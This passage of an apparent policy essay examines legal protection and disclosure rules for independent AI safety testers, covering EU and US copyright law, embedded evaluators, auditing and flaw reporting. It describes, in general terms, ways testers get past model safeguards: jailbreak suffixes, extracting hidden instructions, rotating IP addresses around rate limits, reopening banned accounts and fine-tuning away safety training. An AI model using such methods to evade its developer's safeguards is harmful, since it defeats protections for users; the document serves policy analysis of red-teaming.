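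- do not use their findings to threaten anyone, though disclosure under policies and timelines agreed beforehand does not count as a threat; and
- follow the developer's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, under which it can hold up publication for at most 30 business days, except where a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

The first three conditions depend on intention, so an evaluator who crashes a server by accident keeps the protection. None of the five requires evaluators to prove that they were testing for safety, presumably because the developer has already considered this when selecting them. Vetting therefore largely replaces the purpose limit in Article 6 of the Software Directive. The code's own purpose limit binds the developer, which may use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk. The developer also may not train its models on their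 tests without express permission.

The promise is weak because it protects only the evaluators who get this access. Developers have to publish the criteria for assessing applications, but they write those criteria themselves and decide how many evaluators are "adequate". They can skip the free access for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The part of the code on tests before release has no equivalent promise against retaliation. Someone who tested the public version after their application failed would have no protection. A developer could keep every promise in the code and still ban "unsolicited safety testing", as OpenAI does.

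It is also unclear what evaluators could do if a developer broke its promise. They are not parties to the code, so they might have to complain to the AI Office and hope that it acted.

### Auditing the whole company

A financial auditor sees a company's private records and publishes an opinion that investors can rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar role for AI auditors, who would examine a developer's models, computing hardware and management, check its claims about safety and security, and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and good practice.

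How far anyone can rely on an audit depends on how much the auditor had to take on trust, so the study defines four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What the audit involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with considerable reliance on what the company provides | Recommended baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on company statements and a broader look at the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
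| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted and a wider range of systems and processes examined | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The top two levels are not currently feasible, for technical or organisational reasons, so every audit leaves some possibility that the developer has misled the auditor. An audit may also become outdated within days as the developer changes the model or the software around it. The study therefore recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings and automatically withdraw the findings when those assumptions no longer hold.

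To stop developers from choosing lenient auditors, the study recommends standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. A separate body would oversee auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as a public board oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Several contributors to the study work for organisations, including METR and Apollo, that might do these audits.

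The study also recommends legal protection for "good-faith safety research and auditing" if auditors follow established best practices. Anthropic's rules for cybersecurity evaluations could be an early example. This condition seems fairer than a list of approved names because a newcomer can meet it by working carefully. However, small research groups might struggle to afford the required security.

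There are currently few auditors to accredit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. A piece in Fortune (2026) argued that the FRONTIER Act, since revised, would help by creating a market for verification outside the companies. Accreditation might also attract new firms, though strict entry requirements could protect the existing few from competition.

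### Developers choosing their examiners

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators. Anthropic was the first to commit to them, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. In October six METR employees started work at Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

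The comparison with banks is awkward, since a bank does not appoint its supervisor and cannot dismiss it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

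Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, raises "inconvenient questions" about the same arrangement, above all whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

Anthropic is not unusual in choosing its examiners. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers' use of outside evaluators in 2025:

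| Developer | Outside evaluators | Deepest access reported | Longest continuous access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Versions from before release | Not given |
| OpenAI | Nine, including METR and two government bodies | A version without safety training or filters | Two to three weeks |
| Google DeepMind | Unnamed | A version with its safety filters off | Three to five weeks |
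| xAI | Unnamed | A version without safety training or filters | More than five weeks |
| Z.ai | An academy under a Chinese ministry | A version without safety training or filters | Not given |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

The companies supplied much of this information in a survey. Google paid its evaluators and let them choose their methods, but its own experts judged how serious the results were and wrote the reports. If a company does not name its evaluators, outsiders cannot check whether they were independent or even competent.

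Supporters of the arrangement at Anthropic can reply that METR has already disagreed with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is a real disagreement about an important safety measure, though METR still endorsed the reassuring conclusion. A better test would be a finding that threatened to delay a profitable release.

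Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still require METR to remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

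Anthropic is working with other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with more. Several evaluators are harder to co-opt than one, and they may notice different things. But if Anthropic selects them all, a critic may still find it hard to get access.

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter meant to specify what would make embedded evaluators credible. The signatories ask developers to use several evaluator organisations and to give them the same access as senior staff who do comparable work. No evaluator should have other significant business with the developer, which could be difficult for a large consultancy. The signatories also want funding that continues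 when the findings are unflattering and protection against retaliatory lawsuits, so they evidently think that even invited evaluators with a contract need a safe harbour.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the arrangement may accomplish little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Even with all of these conditions in place, a developer could end the arrangement unless a law or contract prevented it.

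### Evaluators chosen by a public authority

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets national regulators approve "vetted researchers", who can then obtain internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, show that they can keep the data secure, and undertake to publish their results free of charge.

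If the regulator approves an application, it requires the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes within 15 days if it does not have the data or if handing it over would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative. Researchers may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU and the measures against them. Under Article 40, an official with no stake in the findings therefore checks both the researchers and their purpose before the research begins.

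This procedure would answer much of the objection that developers could choose their own examiners, but Article 40 does little for AI testers. It covers only services that the Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It provides access to data, but it does not permit anyone to bypass a model's safeguards, and it does not protect testers' accounts from suspension. The requirement to belong to a research organisation would also exclude an independent artist such as Reid Southen, though a separate rule on publicly accessible data is open to researchers at nonprofits.

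In the US, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Unlike METR, which works by invitation, these evaluators would have access by law, so a developer could not withdraw it.

Commenting on a different framework for regulating frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggested that government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch, because there are only about five leading developers. But the strength of a requirement to assess every major release would depend on the agency's capacity to keep up. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against relying entirely on governments for this expertise, and the British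 incident shows that official evaluators can also lose control of a test.

Approved evaluators, whoever chooses them, can examine things that outsiders with an account cannot see. But there are few of them, and they can test only what their agreements and budgets allow. People with an ordinary account who knew a less common language could find the gap in GPT-4's safeguards for such languages. The signatories of the September letter therefore describe embedded evaluators as complementing, not replacing, broader access for independent researchers.

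## The objection that copyright is the wrong law to change

Article 6 is part of copyright law, and a testing exemption modelled on it might be too. Critics object that copyright hardly restricts AI testing, so an exception to it would leave the real obstacles in place. This argument has been seriously tested once, in the United States, when researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and the Copyright Office turned them down in 2024.

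### The American request

Section 1201 forbids bypassing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Congress wrote some permanent exceptions into the section, including one for interoperability that closely resembles Article 6. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Anyone who wants one must show that the ban is hindering a lawful use of copyrighted works, or probably will within three years.

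According to the Register's advice in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Jonathan Weiss petitioned for permission to get past access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy then asked for a broader exemption that also covered other harmful output. A group of academics joined them, including several who had written the 2024 paper on safe harbours. The supporters regarded three barriers as technical locks: user accounts, rate limits (caps on how many requests someone can send in a given time) and the safeguards that block harmful answers.

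Three sets of opponents replied. ACT, an app industry association, said the proposal had no clear limits and could damage "all software markets". The bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared it would cover any disc player with AI in it. The most damaging argument came from a coalition called Joint Creators II, which said the researchers had not identified any lock they needed to break. It argued that their problem was the companies' terms of service, and that the Office could not excuse anyone from a contract. Opponents also thought it was too early to act while Congress and several agencies were still working on rules for AI.

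The Register, Shira Perlmutter, addressed the worry about disc players by narrowing the request to what the evidence concerned, which was testing a generative AI system on a company's servers without the company's permission. The supporters' wording would not have covered such testing, because it required a lawfully acquired device or the operator's authorisation.

On the narrower request, Perlmutter considered the researchers' work valuable and probably not an infringement of copyright. If a company could make a claim at all, she thought all four factors of fair use, the main American defence to copyright claims, would favour the researchers. They lost because she concluded that "contractual terms of service and their enforcement by the platforms" restricted their work, and that an exemption from section 1201 would change neither. She also noted that the academics' own paper had said a legal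 safe harbour would not prevent account suspensions.

The researchers had offered two main examples of obstruction. *Masterkey*, a jailbreaking study, left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because repeated attempts led to suspension. Reid Southen lost his Midjourney accounts, but he opened two more and finished his project. Neither example involved a threat to use section 1201. *Masterkey* also tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble, as did several other studies.

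Successful studies are weak evidence that testers are free to work, because abandoned research leaves no paper to cite. But the Register's question was narrower, and the evidence supported her answer, since nobody could name a project that someone had dropped because of section 1201.

The final rule followed her advice, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. The Office stressed that a refusal is not a judgment on the merits of the research. Ritti (2024), in *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions*, quotes the Office describing section 1201 as "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies".

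### Testing methods that probably do not breach section 1201

To explain its refusal to grant the exemption, the U.S. Copyright Office had to go through the usual ways of testing a model and say why section 1201 did not seem to cover them. That explanation may have helped testers more than the exemption would have.

A password system is a standard example of an access control, and a tester who hacked into one could well break the law. But the researchers had described using valid passwords in ways the terms of service forbade. Most federal trial courts that have considered the point have held that misusing a valid password is not circumvention. The Office took the same view of opening a new account after a ban, though it said it did not approve of the practice.

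Rate limits also fail to qualify as access controls, but for a different reason. An access control requires the user to supply something, such as a password, before letting them in, whereas a rate limit only requires them to stop sending requests for a while. Many testers write scripts that wait longer each time they receive an error message. These scripts respect the limit, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to write them. Other testers switch between internet addresses so that their requests seem to come from different places. The Office thought this was probably not circumvention either, but it had little evidence about the practice and relied on one court's decision about blocked addresses.

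The Office distinguished three kinds of safeguard: filters on a model's inputs and outputs, hidden instructions that the developer adds to the user's prompt, and training that makes the model less likely to give harmful answers. None requires the user to enter a key, and "a near infinite variety of prompts" gets through. In one study that the Office cites, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to evade them. The system processes a jailbreak in the same way as any other prompt, so the jailbreak does not technically switch off or bypass anything. The closest thing to conventional circumvention was a string of apparently random characters that testers add to a prompt to defeat the model's training, but the Office thought even this might do no more than a cleverly worded request.

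Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, can also weaken the model's safeguards. Developers' customers sometimes weaken them by accident while adapting a model for ordinary work. The Office doubted that safeguards so easily weakened could count as an effective lock.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that must be consulted on these exemptions, agreed about accounts and rate limits. It disagreed about one kind of jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model reveal its hidden instructions. Developers train their models to keep these instructions secret, so the NTIA considered extracting them to be circumvention. It therefore supported an exemption, and wanted to drop the requirement for a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission. The disagreement still matters to testers who want to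 read a chatbot's hidden instructions.

Perlmutter had "significant reservations" about the NTIA's version. Earlier exemptions covered things that people had lawfully acquired or could lawfully access, whereas this one would have applied mainly to other people's servers. She would have had to consider the risk of abuse and the cost of answering large numbers of queries, which might affect a company's ability to offer a free service. A legislator would have to consider the same risk and cost. A tester with a free account uses the developer's hardware, whereas decompiling a program on one's own computer costs the program's owner nothing.

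The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that the Hacking Policy Council had repeatedly asked the Office to confirm that common techniques were lawful under section 1201. The confirmation has one advantage over an exemption, which lasts only three years. Perlmutter also warned that an exemption could do harm by implying that anyone outside it was breaking the law, when they probably were not. Her warning is a good argument against adding a testing exemption to copyright law anywhere.

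The Office's view does not bind the courts, though, and it depends on how the systems in the 2024 evidence worked. A developer that encrypted part of its service, or required a separate key for it, would have a much better claim that it controls access.

### The next round of exemptions

The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. In a notice of 28 October 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office proposed renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The Office sorted that exemption and the new requests into ten classes for further argument.

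Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, lists six classes: captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, repair and two on video games. None of them concerns AI testing, so a request about it could appear only in the other four. If there is one, its supporters must file their evidence by 7 December 2026, and they will need proof, which they lacked in 2024, that section 1201 itself deters researchers. If there is none, they will probably have to wait for the cycle that takes effect in 2030, because the deadline for new petitions passed in August.

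According to Gayed, the same notice confirmed that an existing exemption lets academic researchers at nonprofit institutions break digital locks on copyrighted works to compile AI training data. No exemption mentions testing the finished model. This difference is odd as AI policy but makes sense as copyright law, because the books and films behind those locks are copyrighted and the answers a chatbot refuses to give are not.

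### Why users of hosted models have little protection in the EU

European software law is equally awkward to apply to AI testing. Articles 5(3) and 6, which cover studying a running program and decompiling it, protect people who have a right to use a copy. Someone who installs a chatbot app has a copy of the app, so both articles apply to it. But the app normally only sends and displays messages. The model stays on the developer's servers, so users normally have no copy of it.

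In one sense, the user does not need a copyright exemption. All the copying of the model happens on the developer's machines, so a person who only sends prompts probably does nothing that copyright reserves to the rightholder. Jailbreaking a hosted chatbot would then not be a copyright matter under European law, which is also the US Copyright Office's view of US law.

This helps testers less than it seems to, because they also lose the directive's protection against restrictive contract terms. Article 8 voids terms that conflict with the rights to study and decompile a program. If the user of a hosted model has neither right, Article 8 does not void a ban on jailbreaking.

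A tester's lawyer could argue that Article 5(3) covers hosted models. The article applies to someone with a right "to use a copy", and nothing in its wording requires the copy to be on the user's own computer. A ChatGPT subscriber is, loosely speaking, running a copy on OpenAI's servers. If a court accepted this argument, then under the SAS ruling OpenAI probably could not forbid subscribers to study the model merely because it disliked their purpose.

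This argument is respectable but would probably fail. Article 5(3) covers only what users learn while performing acts such as loading and running the program, and with a hosted model the developer performs nearly all of those acts. The SAS case concerned copies that WPL had bought. Even if a tester won, Article 5(3) might protect investigating how the model works more clearly than counting its dangerous answers.

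### Whether model weights are a computer program

People who download a model have a copy of its weights, but it is less clear that the weights are a computer program. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) distinguishes the weights from the software that trains and runs a model. Copyright can protect that software as a program, but whether it protects the weights is an open question. The US Copyright Office also said in 2024 that nobody had conclusively settled whether generative models were copyrightable.

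One argument for giving model weights copyright protection is that they govern how a model responds to a request, much as machine code governs how an ordinary program behaves. Someone who takes a model copies every weight. The developer also chose the training data, the algorithm and the settings, and a court might regard those choices as authorship.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that American copyright may not cover model weights. An automatic process computes the weights, so they lack a direct human author. They are also largely functional, and copyright excludes systems and methods of operation. The paper rejects the comparison with machine code because machine code is usually a translation of something a programmer wrote, while the weights have no human-written version. EU law similarly protects a program only if it is its author's own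 intellectual creation.

The arguments against protection seem stronger when they concern the numbers themselves. The Court of Justice's 2024 ruling on Sony's games does not settle the matter. The court denied protection to values in a console's memory because nobody could use them to reproduce the program, whereas anyone with a model's weights can reproduce the model. The ruling is more applicable to the temporary values a model produces while working out an answer, which researchers read, and sometimes change, to see what is happening inside it. By the court's reasoning, reading or changing these values probably does not infringe copyright in the program that runs the model.

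Other people may have rights in the weights even if the developer has none. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) finds that the US Copyright Act does not make clear whether weights contain copies of the works used in training. It suggests that a book could count as fixed in the weights if someone can reliably reproduce it from them. Any such rights would belong to authors and publishers, so the developer could not waive them by giving permission to test the model.

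Testers in Europe could be worse off if copyright did not protect weights. Article 5(3) of the directive lets anyone entitled to run a program study it, and Article 8 voids any licence term that forbids this. These rules cover a model only if its weights count as a program. Otherwise, the developer can restrict testing through an ordinary contract.

The Court of Justice reached much the same result for databases in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015). PR Aviation ran a price comparison site that took flight data from Ryanair's website, contrary to the airline's terms of use. The EU's Database Directive limits what contracts can forbid, but the court held that those limits do not apply to databases the directive does not protect. Ryanair could therefore restrict the use of its data by contract more freely than if the directive had protected it.

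Testers who got a downloaded model from someone other than its developer would still have one advantage over PR Aviation, because a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who accepted it. Licences for downloadable models also commonly allow people to run and modify them, so the dispute may rarely arise. Where a licence is silent or restrictive, retraining a model to remove its safeguards would be riskier than running it, because Article 5(3) does not cover alterations.

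### What other laws still forbid

Even a perfect copyright exemption would leave a tester of hosted models exposed to liability under at least three other kinds of law. Someone who tests a downloaded model on their own computer faces much less legal risk.

| Law | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Sending prompts probably infringes nothing | Running or retraining it needs permission if the weights are a program |
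| Contract | The terms can forbid testing, and the developer can close the account | The licence can set limits, but there is no account to close |
| Trade secrets | Weights, filters and hidden instructions may all qualify | Weights that the developer has published are no longer secret |
| Computer misuse | The risk is greatest for people who return after a ban or reach other users' data | Little risk on the tester's own machine |

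Contract matters most for hosted models. A developer that sued a tester for breach would usually have to prove some loss, which could be difficult if the test had used only a few euros' worth of computing. But the developer can close the tester's account without proving anything or going to court.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and belongs to someone who has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a closed model almost certainly qualify. The directive permits people to take apart products on the market, but this may not help a tester because, according to its introduction, a contract can rule out reverse engineering unless the law limits such contracts. Terms of service that ban probing could therefore also help a developer with a trade secrets claim.

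How much this matters depends on the test. Someone who measures how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice records answers that any customer could obtain, so they have probably not taken a secret. A tester who reconstructs a filter's rules, or gets the model to output its hidden instructions, faces more legal risk.

Directive 2013/40/EU, on attacks against information systems, requires member states to make it a crime to intentionally gain access to a system "without right" by breaching a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Its introduction says that a breach of terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability, which ought to protect someone who jailbreaks a model through their own account. A safety filter also controls what the model outputs, not who can enter the system. But if a tester's prompt caused an AI agent to open another customer's files,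 a prosecutor would have a much stronger case. The directive also covers intentionally and seriously disrupting a system by sending it data, so an extreme volume of queries could be a crime. It sets only minimum rules, and national laws can go further.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, but not when they use the access they have for an improper purpose. This helps a tester with a valid account, although the court left open whether a contract alone can close off part of a computer.

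A tester who comes back after a ban is in a weaker position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company lost its authorisation once Facebook told it to stop, and that it broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by carrying on. Southen responded to bans by opening new accounts, which was probably safe under section 1201 but is one of the things most likely to cause trouble under the act. To sue under the act, a company normally has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which would rule out suits over many small tests.

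A right that depends on having a copy of the model would mostly benefit people who test downloaded models, and they need it least. The US Copyright Office found no evidence that anything had hindered research on such models.

### Borrowing the form of Article 6

Someone who wants to use Article 6 as a model can accept nearly all of this. The exemption is in copyright law because copyright prevented Europe's software companies from reading machine code in 1991. For people who test hosted models, the main obstacles are a contract and the developer's control of the servers. The part worth borrowing is the rule's form. It permits a defined act for a defined purpose without the rightholder's consent, and no contract can take that permission away.

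The most valuable part of the EU exemption is that it overrides contracts. The exemption that researchers requested in the United States would not have done so. Even if the Librarian of Congress had granted their request in full, OpenAI and Midjourney could still have forbidden the same tests in their terms.

Critics can still reply that overriding contracts would not keep a tester's account open. Paragraph 6 of the illustrative clause restricts suspensions for that reason, but it is more intrusive than Article 6 because it obliges a company to keep serving a customer it wants to drop. It is more like the order that made Microsoft give its competitors information, which the Commission could obtain only by proving that a dominant company had abused its position.

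The rule would also have to cover several areas of law, but in the EU this might take less rewriting than expected. The Trade Secrets Directive already lets people acquire a secret in any way that EU or national law allows. The directive on attacks against information systems defines "without right" by reference to national law as well as the owner's authorisation, which suggests that a member state could permit testing without waiting for an amendment. A single clear permission might therefore take effect under both directives, but saying so expressly, as paragraph 5 of the clause does, would be safer.

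This would be harder in the United States. States make most contract law and have their own computer crime laws, so Congress would have to override state law as well as amend several federal acts. Congress has overridden private contracts for a related reason before, in the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids standard terms that stop customers from publishing honest reviews. The Copyright Office could not have done anything similar, because it can recommend exemptions only to section 1201. It suggested that Congress might wish to act on AI research.

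The politics would be difficult whichever law was changed. In 1991 the EU created strong copyright protection for programs and the decompilation exemption in the same directive, so large software suppliers gained protection from the law that limited them. AI developers already have their contracts, trade secrets and control of their servers, and a testing law would take some of that away. In return, they would probably demand strict limits on what testers may do with their results and whom they may tell, as the software suppliers did.

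## Whether testers may publish what they find

Software suppliers secured Article 6(2)(b) of the directive, which bans sharing decompiled information except where interoperability requires it. The same rule in a law on AI testing would prevent most of the good that testing can do. The developer must know about a flaw to fix it, and other developers need to check whether their models share it. Regulators may have to act, users may want to stop relying on the model, and other researchers should repeat the test before anyone puts much trust in the result.

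### Why secrecy cost little in 1991

The European Union created the exemption partly so that components from different manufacturers could work together, according to the directive's introduction. A compatible product achieves this by itself. The accounting firm's customers can open their old files without knowing the format, so the converter is just as useful if the firm keeps the format secret. The main drawback is that other firms have to repeat the work.

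A safety test produces no equivalent of the converter. Suppose a hospital tests a chatbot, finds that it gives dangerous advice and decides not to buy it. The hospital has benefited, but its patients may go on using the same chatbot at home, and the next hospital has to repeat the test. The 1991 directive's secrecy rule also kept information from a developer's competitors, whereas secrecy here would keep customers from learning that a product was unsafe.

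### Five ways to handle a finding

The rule closest to Article 6 would let testers use the results in their own work but tell nobody. A dangerous method would be less likely to leak, but the flaw would stay in the model, where anyone else may find it.

Testers could instead report to the developer only. The developer of a hosted model can repair it for every user at once, so it makes sense to tell the developer first about most flaws. But the developer may do nothing, or may not consider the problem a flaw. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found that companies were slow to include some attacks in their disclosure policies. Researchers published the first academic model extraction attack in 2016, but no company clearly invited reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Companies were much quicker to include jailbreaks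 and prompt injection. A developer also has less reason to hurry if nobody else will hear of the flaw. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, cite research showing that outside disclosure greatly sped up companies' repairs of ordinary software.

A public authority could compare reports about several developers and, if the law allowed, order a repair. Dangerous details are also safer with an authority than with the public. In practice, though, few AI researchers seem to know about bodies such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which have long experience with software flaws and have begun to handle AI ones. CISA's form has at least 18 required fields, compared with four on OpenAI's form for security bugs. An authority may also keep what it learns to itself. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the British and American government bodies that test OpenAI's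 models prefer to keep some of their full findings private.

Coordinated disclosure with a deadline gives the developer time to fix a flaw before the tester publishes it, without letting the developer suppress the finding. But the deadline, typically 90 days, may pass before the fix is ready. In 2015, according to Tech Brew, Google published a flaw that Microsoft had not yet patched, and Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha". AI has made such cases more likely by finding flaws faster than people can fix them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws that its models had found in open source software, and it knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026).

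Deadlines are also harder to apply to AI models, because it may not be clear whether the developer has repaired the flaw. A model that gave a harmful answer in 3% of conversations might still do so in 1% after a fix. Developers can also change a hosted model without telling anyone, so that the tester can no longer reproduce the original result.

Free publication is the fastest way to tell users about a problem, and it lets other researchers check the finding. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written for an international group of government AI safety bodies, recommends publishing as much as possible by default. But it would withhold jailbreak methods from the public, because a full account would give malicious people step-by-step instructions. Many people already post jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, which Longpre and colleagues attribute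 partly to confusion about where to report them.

### Flaws that several models share

A jailbreak written for one model often works on others, so telling only that model's developer may not be enough. Much of the work on this problem builds on Longpre and colleagues' *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). The FLARE-AI group drew on it to define a flaw broadly as anything that lets a system violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not involve an attacker or have harmed anyone yet, so bad medical advice counts as much as a jailbreak does.

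The FLARE-AI group compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. AI researchers had repeatedly asked the group where to report a flaw found in several developers' models. Often they had to fill in several forms, which ranged from seven to 53 fields. The group found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. Only two of the forms asked whether the tester had already published the flaw or was about to, though recipients said they needed this information to decide what to deal with first.

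Some findings, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, may be illegal even to keep as evidence. Only one of the 12 systems came with guidance on this.

The group built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, that turns one form into a report the tester can download or send to several developers, databases and coordinating bodies at once. Only six fields are required, and by default the tool keeps no copy of the report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all advised on the design. The tool does not yet prepare reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office, and Longpre and colleagues have not yet tested whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

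### What developers let people publish

Approved evaluators see more than ordinary testers but usually have less freedom to publish. The table combines the Future of Life Institute's findings from November 2025 with its July 2026 update. Much of the information comes from the companies themselves.

| Developer | Evaluators it invites | People in its bounty programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May publish after the company reviews and possibly redacts the report | Must sign a non-disclosure agreement for the model safety programme |
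| OpenAI | Free to publish tests of a released model, but need approval for earlier tests | Must keep all findings confidential in the biology programme |
| Google | Company publishes a summary and has the final say on it | Choose when to publish, but should give notice |
| Meta | Not specified | Must give the company reasonable time to investigate |
| xAI | May publish after company review (2025) | Must wait until the company closes the report; model behaviour excluded |
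| Z.ai | May publish without approval after release (2025) | No programme found |

Z.ai had the most generous rule for evaluators in 2025, but by the 2026 update it reported commissioning no outside testing before release.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Evaluators need OpenAI's written approval to publish, and a model version's outputs are confidential if OpenAI has not released that version by the planned publication date. An evaluator who found a serious flaw in an early version that OpenAI never released might therefore be unable to publish the evidence. OpenAI says it checks reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular have all published reports after such a review. But the excerpts do not limit OpenAI to those two grounds for refusing approval.

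*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a compromise in which the public gets a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators get the full one. The company could correct factual errors but should have no undue influence on the conclusions. This seems better than leaving publication to the company, provided a regulator receives the full report. Otherwise nobody outside the company and the auditor would know what the public version left out.

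Non-disclosure agreements in bounty programmes can stop testers from warning other companies. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its biology test questions, and the agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding. If the same jailbreak had worked on Claude, the tester apparently could not have told Anthropic. Anthropic's private programme, which pays up to $35,000 for a jailbreak, lets participants reveal only that it exists and that they take part.

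Anthropic's rules for conventional security flaws are more open, though less open than they first appear. In its May 2026 bounty policy, Anthropic "fully" supports researchers' right to publish and asks "only" that they coordinate the timing. But it also asks them not to reveal that a flaw even exists until they have its written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving that confirmation. Researchers may report similar flaws to other organisations. In an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic asked them to send each affected organisation a separate report.

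When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to publish the details of serious flaws after 30 days and of others after 45, or after a patch comes out. Outsiders who find flaws in Anthropic's own systems could reasonably expect a similar timetable. Anthropic's bounty excludes jailbreaks, and it is unclear whether people who email the company about one have to wait for permission to publish.

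In May 2026, Anthropic relaxed its secrecy rules for the roughly 50 organisations that use its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. It let them share their findings with regulators, software maintainers and the press (The Next Web, *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*). Representative Josh Gottheimer had argued that nobody should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks (Quartz, 2026). His argument applies equally well to a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, although the flaws in this case were in other software, not in Mythos.

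### Two findings about one chatbot

Suppose a tester asks a public chatbot 1,000 questions about medicines, and doctors judge 30 of the answers dangerous. One of those answers is that high doses of ibuprofen are safe for a patient on blood thinners.

The tester can publish this finding in full, including the questions, the answers, the model version and the doctors' judgments. The AAIMES Network also recommends giving a confidence interval, the range in which the true failure rate probably lies. Here it would be about 2% to 4% for similar questions. Knowing that the chatbot is wrong about ibuprofen hardly helps a criminal, but it lets patients protect themselves immediately. Waiting 90 days for the developer to respond would leave them at risk. The tester might still hold back some of the questions, but only because developers could train their models on them and make a later test meaningless.

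The same tester then finds that a certain type of request gets the chatbot to explain how to make a toxic gas in 40 of 100 attempts. Publishing the requests would let anyone with an account get the same explanation. The people the gas might hurt may never have used the chatbot, and reading about the flaw would not help them protect themselves.

The tester can still tell the public that the model's safeguards fail on questions about chemical weapons, how often they fail, and when the developer learned of it. The developer needs the exact requests and answers, and a government body could have them too. Without those details, readers must take the 40% failure rate on trust, and the developer might dispute it. A government body that had them could repeat the test and confirm the result.

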